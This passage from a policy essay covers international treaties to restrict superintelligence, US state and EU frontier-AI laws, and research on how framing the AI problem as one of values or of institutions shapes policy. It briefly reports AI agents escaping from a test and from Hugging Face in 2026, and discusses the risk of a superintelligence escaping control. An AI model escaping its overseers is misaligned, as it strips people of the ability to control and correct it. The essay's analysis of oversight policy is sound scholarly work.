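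The two proposals differ on who makes the decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares would create a council of 15 governments, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority could order an inspection. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its team's version, the council starts with only the United States and China, which must agree on everything. So either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, although each would also keep watch through its intelligence agencies. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

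Gathering chips in a few known places makes such an attack easier. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as useful and point to Iran, which agreed to run its uranium centrifuges at only two sites. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. A government deciding whether to sign might see those strikes as a reason to refuse.

The whole plan depends on the belief that AI is dangerous enough to justify it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as nearly certain, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough, because governments act against far smaller risks from nuclear power. They expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger.

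Two people who both put the risk from AI at 10% could still disagree about when to launch. By Bostrom's formula, if safety research cut that risk by only 5% a year, people who cared only about those now alive should launch immediately. In response to the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he remarks that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

A treaty would also need a stated purpose for the extra time. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares set no end date, yet seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped prepare for it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree on the methods, and a globally monitored project can proceed carefully. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. These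 conditions concern safety and control, and none requires people to decide what superintelligence should be used for before building it.

Other treaties would be less strict. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes one that would allow training above a threshold, but only with rigorous oversight and audits.

### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

No government has adopted anything close to these treaties. Existing laws mostly require companies to explain how they manage the danger and to report when something goes wrong.

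| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Operations used in training | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
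| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the European Commission can test models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws apply only to models a hundred times larger than the treaty's ceiling. Their main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". All three define this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

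California's SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so promising more exposes it to more legal risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). But it can also weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This would let a company lawfully remove a promise to pause, like the one Anthropic withdrew, from its framework.

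New York's legislators at first went further. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version that would have barred companies from releasing a model if they judged that it created an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text of that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the ban on release. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

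Illinois then became the first state to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A late draft of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company or being paid according to the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The audit also compares the company with its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company that set easy standards could therefore pass every year.

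The European Union gives its regulator more power. Companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful models, and the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the largest fine would be about $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A company that size could treat New York's fine as a modest price for doing what it wanted, as the parents in Haifa did with theirs. But the AI Act mainly covers models that reach the European market, and it exempts much of the earlier research and testing.

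None of these laws limits how fast companies develop AI or requires them to justify building a more powerful model. A company could comply with all three state laws while training a model ten times larger every year. The state laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so they do little to regulate military uses of AI.

California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap when they wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law therefore relies on developers' values for much of what it does not require. Its defenders can reply that legislators need evidence before they can sensibly limit the pace of development, and that incident reports will provide some.

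### One very large training run

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times larger than any it has done before, and the government has to decide whether to allow it.

An adviser who holds the institutions view would start with the company's rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a pact but nobody enforced it elsewhere, it might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. This adviser would probably recommend against refusing alone. The government could allow the run on condition that inspectors test the model at intervals and can halt the run. At the same time, it could offer China a limit on the next run that both countries could verify.

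An adviser who holds the values view would ask what the run is for. If the company wants to find new drugs, a smaller and more specialised model might be enough. If only the large model would work, the adviser would have to weigh its benefits against the danger. On Jones's assumptions, a 6% risk of extinction is too high if AI only speeds up growth, but acceptable if it also halves the death rate. If the main purpose is to overtake a competitor, the adviser would advise against the run, even if every rival had accepted inspections.

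The advisers could both approve the run, for different reasons. They would disagree most clearly if every company had agreed to strict safety tests but the run's purpose was trivial, because the institutions adviser would then have few objections left.

Both views need an estimate of the danger, and experts disagree about it. A comment on *New report*, a LessWrong post about the MIRI team's agreement, describes one dispute. Some people want to keep scaling up to the most powerful AI that humans can confidently control, because such an AI would speed up safety research. Bostrom's plan for a brief, late pause relies on a similar hope. Others think an AI able to do the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust.

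A mistaken approval would be harder to correct than a mistaken refusal. The company could carry out a refused run the following year, though a year's benefits would be lost. But Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

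In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both broadly kept to the limit, but the world's stock of warheads grew until 1986. The rule somewhat hindered work on larger warheads, though neither government had given up the aim of building a bigger arsenal.

A treaty on AI could succeed in the same limited way. If every country obeyed a cap on training runs but used the time to build better autonomous weapons with the models it already had, inspectors would still report full compliance. The treaty would appear to be working, so it would be hard to notice that policymakers had mistaken a problem of values for one of institutions.

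The opposite mistake is to appeal to the conscience of people who cannot comply without losing out to rivals. In the game with two developers, if campaigners persuade only one to be careful, that developer ends up worse off than if both had raced, and the one that still races does best of all. Seeing this may also discourage others from being careful.

This second kind of failure usually becomes obvious sooner, because the race continues, but it leaves little that can be reused. A body that has been enforcing the wrong limit at least has inspectors, who could enforce a better one after a vote. That is a reason to start with institutions when the diagnosis is uncertain, as long as their aims are easy to revise. MIRI's version includes a review every three years, though any fundamental change would need the consent of both the United States and China.

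Both remedies may fail if the parties disagree about the facts. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to accept inspectors, and it will take an appeal to its conscience as an insult. A convincing demonstration of the danger would do more to win its cooperation.

### Preparing to stop

Someone unsure which view is right can still support building the ability to pause AI and decide later whether to use that ability. On the institutions view, a pact between rivals is not credible without it. On the values view, a public that decided to wait would need a way to enforce that decision.

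MIRI suggests how the United States and China might work toward binding limits on AI in stages. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own AI chips. Their officials would then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs. The two countries would agree to binding limits only after testing verification methods together.

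A government that already had a register of chips could act much sooner in an emergency. The draft treaty allows 120 days for finding and moving chips. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would double in that time.

Protecting whistleblowers also makes sense on either view. A conscientious engineer may keep quiet for fear of being fired, and legal protection achieves nothing if nobody at the company cares enough to speak. Kapoor and colleagues urge resilience, which is useful whatever the reason for an attack or accident.

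Yudkowsky and Soares advise against merely keeping the option to stop. They think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. The option also loses value with time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, in three years a group of chips could do work that now takes 27 times as many. Inspectors who now need to find clusters worth $500,000 would then need to find ones worth about $19,000, even if chips got no cheaper. This is a good argument against preparing slowly, but it does not show that a government should refuse to prepare until it is ready to impose a ban.

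A more troubling objection is that the ability to stop AI is itself dangerous. A government that could halt any data centre could use that power against its opponents while sparing its friends. Laboratories might take more risks because they expected dangerous systems to be stopped. Stout warns that concentrating oversight in a few bodies could create a risk of its own by slowing the spread of the AI systems people need to defend themselves.

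Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips in one place and tracks researchers. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that it is coming has to weigh the new state powers an agreement would certainly create against a private power that may never exist.

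Governments could reduce the danger by making emergency powers expire. In both treaty drafts, the head of the technical agency can tighten the limits on training immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This prevents one official from imposing a permanent ban. In the version where the United States and China must agree on everything, either country could also end an emergency limit by not approving it within the 30 days.

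## Does the description of the problem change policy?

Describing the AI dilemma as a problem of values or of institutions may affect which policy people support, but the description matters much less if they choose it to suit a policy they already want. A minister who hears that AI companies are reckless may want to punish them, while one who hears that they are trapped in a race may want to negotiate an agreement to slow down. But a minister who already wanted such an agreement might prefer the second description.

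### What a frame does

According to Entman's *Framing* (1993), a *frame* describes a situation in a way that makes some aspects more noticeable than others. It can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. During the Cold War, for example, American news reports often presented a foreign civil war as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and favoured American support for the other side.

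The values and institutions views also lead to different moral judgements. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause looks like a betrayal if the problem is one of values. But if institutions are the problem, it looks like what any company would do under the same pressure, so there is less reason to blame anyone.

A frame can also keep people from considering a remedy by omitting it. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders and journalists debated whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and hardly discussed negotiation. Similarly, a debate about whether the United States or China will build superintelligence first omits the possibility that neither will build it.

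In *Frame Reflection* (1994), the policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein argued that facts alone rarely settle such disputes, because each side's frame affects which facts it thinks are relevant. Someone who blames competition for the AI dilemma will want to know how close a company's rivals are, while someone who blames character will want to know what its leaders say in private. Schön and Rein hoped that people could make progress by examining their own frames as well as their opponents'.

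The political scientist Carol Bacchi works backwards from a policy by asking what it represents the problem to be. A government that responds to a shortage of women in senior jobs by offering women training implies that they lack skills. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, which implies that the problem is secrecy rather than speed.

In the best-known framing experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. As Entman reports, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, only 22% chose the certain one.

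Those two descriptions gave the same information, whereas the values and institutions frames make different claims about the cause of the danger. A voter who starts to favour a treaty after hearing that a careful company would lose to its rivals may therefore be responding sensibly to new information.

### A beast or a virus

A series of experiments about crime comes closer to testing whether the way a cause is described changes the remedy people choose. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with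 56% of the "virus" group. The others mostly suggested social reforms, such as better education.

The effect was almost as large when the two reports differed by a single word. It disappeared when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the words alone were not responsible. Few people thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the crime statistics had. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

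Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then ran four experiments with a similar list and found no effect of the metaphor (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014). They added a version of the report that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they asked participants for their preferences before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used. The last experiment had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect.

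Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued in their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, that one of the policies had changed in meaning. People rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that answer, the "beast" group in Steen's last experiment favoured enforcement by about five percentage points more than the "virus" group.

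Researchers who reclassify answers after seeing the results can find what they hoped for, even when they have a good reason to reclassify. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment that offered only police patrols or educational reform. The metaphor made a difference of 7.6 points, which was barely statistically significant.

| Experiment | People who read "beast" or "virus" | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
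|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical words | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, last experiment, first choices as originally classified | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

A German version did not settle the dispute. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) reported a successful replication with 115 people. But a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers counted those answers as the original study had.

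The metaphor probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the first experiment suggested. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor could divide people more than party politics did. But in their 2015 experiment with two policies, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the gap between people who read different metaphors.

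### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Frames could also affect which AI dangers people worry about. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The journal feared that stories about extinction would distract from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

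*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

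The stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

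This is good evidence that worrying about one kind of danger doesn't make a person worry less about the other, at least during the few minutes such an experiment lasts. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, because a person can rate both dangers highly, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

The same finding suggests that campaigners who want a slowdown might do better to start with harms people already fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for campaigning or advocacy organisations, so they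 know the problem well but have an interest in finding a message that works.

A message about jobs might win more support for regulation but lead to the wrong regulation. For example, a law that protected office workers from replacement would do little to stop a laboratory from losing control of an unreleased model.

### An experiment on values and institutions

None of these experiments compares the values view with the institutions view. Researchers could do so by giving all participants the same account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the same estimate of the danger. One group would also read that the agents escaped because the company's leaders cared more about winning than about safety. A second would read that any company that had taken more time would have fallen behind its rivals, and a third would read no explanation.

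Participants would first say in their own words what should be done, because a list of policies might suggest answers. They would then rate policies such as licences, a treaty, professional norms and public deliberation. The researchers would also need to ask participants how likely they think a disaster is. Otherwise they could not tell whether an explanation had changed which policies people preferred or had only frightened them into supporting every policy on the list.

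Judging by the crime experiments, the study would have to be large. Researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a treaty from 50% to 55% would need about 1,560 people in each group. They should also ask the same people again a month later, and include a fourth group that reads both explanations, since voters usually hear from both sides.

### How people in the industry talk about speed

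In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for the frames that people already use, rather than testing frames chosen by researchers, as experiments do. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 posts from verified Twitter accounts, grouping words that appeared in similar contexts into topics such as "existential risk" and "job replacement". They also interviewed 44 people who worked with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who took part both times.

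They identified three main debates: whether to build AI from explicit rules or let its abilities emerge from data, whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to slow AI down or speed it up. People who discussed the morality of AI tended to emphasise either its benefits or its risks, and few weighed one against the other as Jones and Bostrom do.

Some interviewees avoided the moral question altogether. One man said in 2021, "I think I already have my ethics covered." Another said in 2023 that he switched off when he heard words like "catastrophic". When the interviewers asked who should make difficult trade-offs, people consistently named someone other than themselves or their own organisation. A senior policy specialist said his role was to explain the options to those who would choose. If everyone in a company thinks this way, appeals to conscience will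 have little effect until somebody is clearly responsible for the decision.

A person's position in the third debate does not reliably show whether they hold the values view or the institutions view. One person may want to slow down because they think companies are greedy, and another because they think companies cannot trust one another to be careful. A newspaper that reports only that both want a slowdown leaves out the disagreement that matters most for choosing a policy.

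Anthis and colleagues do not claim to have measured whether frames affect AI development. They recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn and based many of their questions on the topics they had already found, so the interviews are not independent evidence that these are the main debates. The last interviews took place in 2023, before AI agents escaped from a test or a leading company paused its training.

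### What polls measure

Polls usually find that people want more caution with AI, but they differ in the alternative they offer. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Support for the rules would probably have been lower if the question had also mentioned falling behind China.

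Small differences in wording seem to matter less. In spring 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a six-month pause in some AI development, depending on how the question was worded. The research group Rethink Priorities worded its question about a pause differently and found 51% support. The two organisations also used different samples, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

Many surveys measure views on regulation rather than on how fast AI should be developed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports broad support for regulation in seven countries, where researchers asked people "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence could strongly agree, but so could someone who wants clear rules so that companies can build it faster.

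In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that in the United States, support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced systems was higher among people who believed AI is risky, but also among those who trusted the government more. These are correlations, so they do not show that persuading people of the risk would change their minds about policy.

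*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that support for legal requirements depends largely on whether people think existing regulation is adequate, and that ideology has little direct effect. If so, showing voters a specific gap in the law might persuade more of them than telling them that AI companies have bad values.

Entman points out that public support for a policy can depend on how a question describes the issue, a problem that better polling cannot solve. He cites research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when a question emphasised civil liberties, and a majority supported compulsory testing when it emphasised public health. If three descriptions of an issue produce 40%, 50% and 60% support, a government cannot find the public's "real" opinion by choosing the highest figure. It would first have to decide which description was fairest, and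 people disagree about that too.

### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. A government that thinks it is in a race has less reason to share safety research or take time over precautions. Other governments may see it hurrying and decide they must too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to describe AI as a shared project that would benefit everyone.

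The game with two developers shows how this could happen without any change in values or rules. Two fairly considerate developers, who each need to be 50% sure that the other will be careful, will both be careful if they are 60% sure. If speeches about a race reduce that confidence to 40%, both will go fast, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that the speeches were right. Purely selfish developers would have raced anyway, so the speeches would make no difference to them.

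This is awkward for the institutions view, because its supporters often explain the danger by saying that companies are caught in a race. The more convincing they are, the less anyone will expect a rival to hold back. They can reduce this effect by also describing cases of restraint, such as OpenAI's two pauses, and by proposing ways for rivals to check on one another.

Warnings about superintelligence can misfire in a similar way. Anthis and colleagues point out that people repeating the message "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can easily drop the second half. Investors and entrepreneurs then hear only that an immensely powerful technology is coming. Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about superintelligence, played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

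American politicians have exaggerated a rival's lead before. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and the United States was well ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false description may have helped start the build-up, but other motives evidently kept it going.

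### Who gets to define the risk?

The main dispute between governments may be over what the danger is. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua University that first appeared in *China Daily*, Dong Ting (2025) asks why countries that sign declarations about shared risks go straight back to competing. Dong answers that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition, because whoever defines the problem gains influence over the remedy.

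In her account, the United States emphasises existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can use its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies also frame the problem to their own advantage when they choose safety tests that suit their methods.

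Dong's description of the United States was already out of date when the article appeared in September 2025. The Trump administration had played down existential risk, and in July it had called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. American companies and researchers still talked about extinction, but this no longer reflected their government's position.

Her general point holds despite this mistake. A definition can give power to whoever supplies it, just as a standard for electrical plugs favours the company that already makes those plugs. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal make a related argument about the word "inevitable". If the pace of AI is already settled, they write, "politics is merely a performance". People who accept that the pace is inevitable will not ask who chose it.

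Dong does not conclude that the risks are imaginary. She wants countries to stop looking for one global framework, try different kinds of regulation, and learn from the results. That could work well for AI in schools or hospitals, where one country's mistake can teach the others, but it would not work for a superintelligence that escaped from the country with the weakest rules. Whether her remedy is adequate therefore depends on which risk is real, and countries cannot settle that by arguing about definitions.

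### Do interests come first?

Dong's examples also support the opposite conclusion, that interests shape frames. If Europe talks about trustworthy AI because it is good at regulation, its interests explain its language. Entman calls the frame in a news report "the imprint of power", since it shows which groups got their version accepted.

Recent name changes fit this explanation. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, less than five months after Trump returned to office, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new American government changed the name to fit its different priorities, and neither country made the change because "safety" had proved inaccurate.

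California's two attempts at a safety law are harder to interpret. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. A year later he signed SB 53, which its supporters presented as a transparency law. The new description may have helped it become law, but SB 53 also required much less of companies, which gave them less reason to oppose it.

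Public opinion may not be enough to overcome such opposition. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported in a 2014 study of 1,779 US policy questions that average citizens had almost no independent influence on government policy, once they accounted for wealthy people and organised interests. Critics have replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same policies, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are even partly right, a frame that shifts public opinion by five points will rarely change a law unless it also persuades people with power.

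But with AI, powerful people may not know where their interests lie. A mill owner knows that higher fees bring in more money, but a president who wants a strong country has to judge whether the first superintelligence would obey the government that built it. A president who thinks it would obey has a reason to race, while one who thinks it would escape has a reason to seek a pact, even though both want their country to be strong. How the problem is described can therefore change policy by changing what leaders believe will serve them.

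The Cold War may offer an example of a description changing policy. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated an entire class of missiles. A leader who accepts that nobody can win a war has less use for a bigger arsenal. But the Soviet Union was also struggling to pay for the arms race, so Gorbachev had a strong reason to want a treaty no matter how the two men described the danger.
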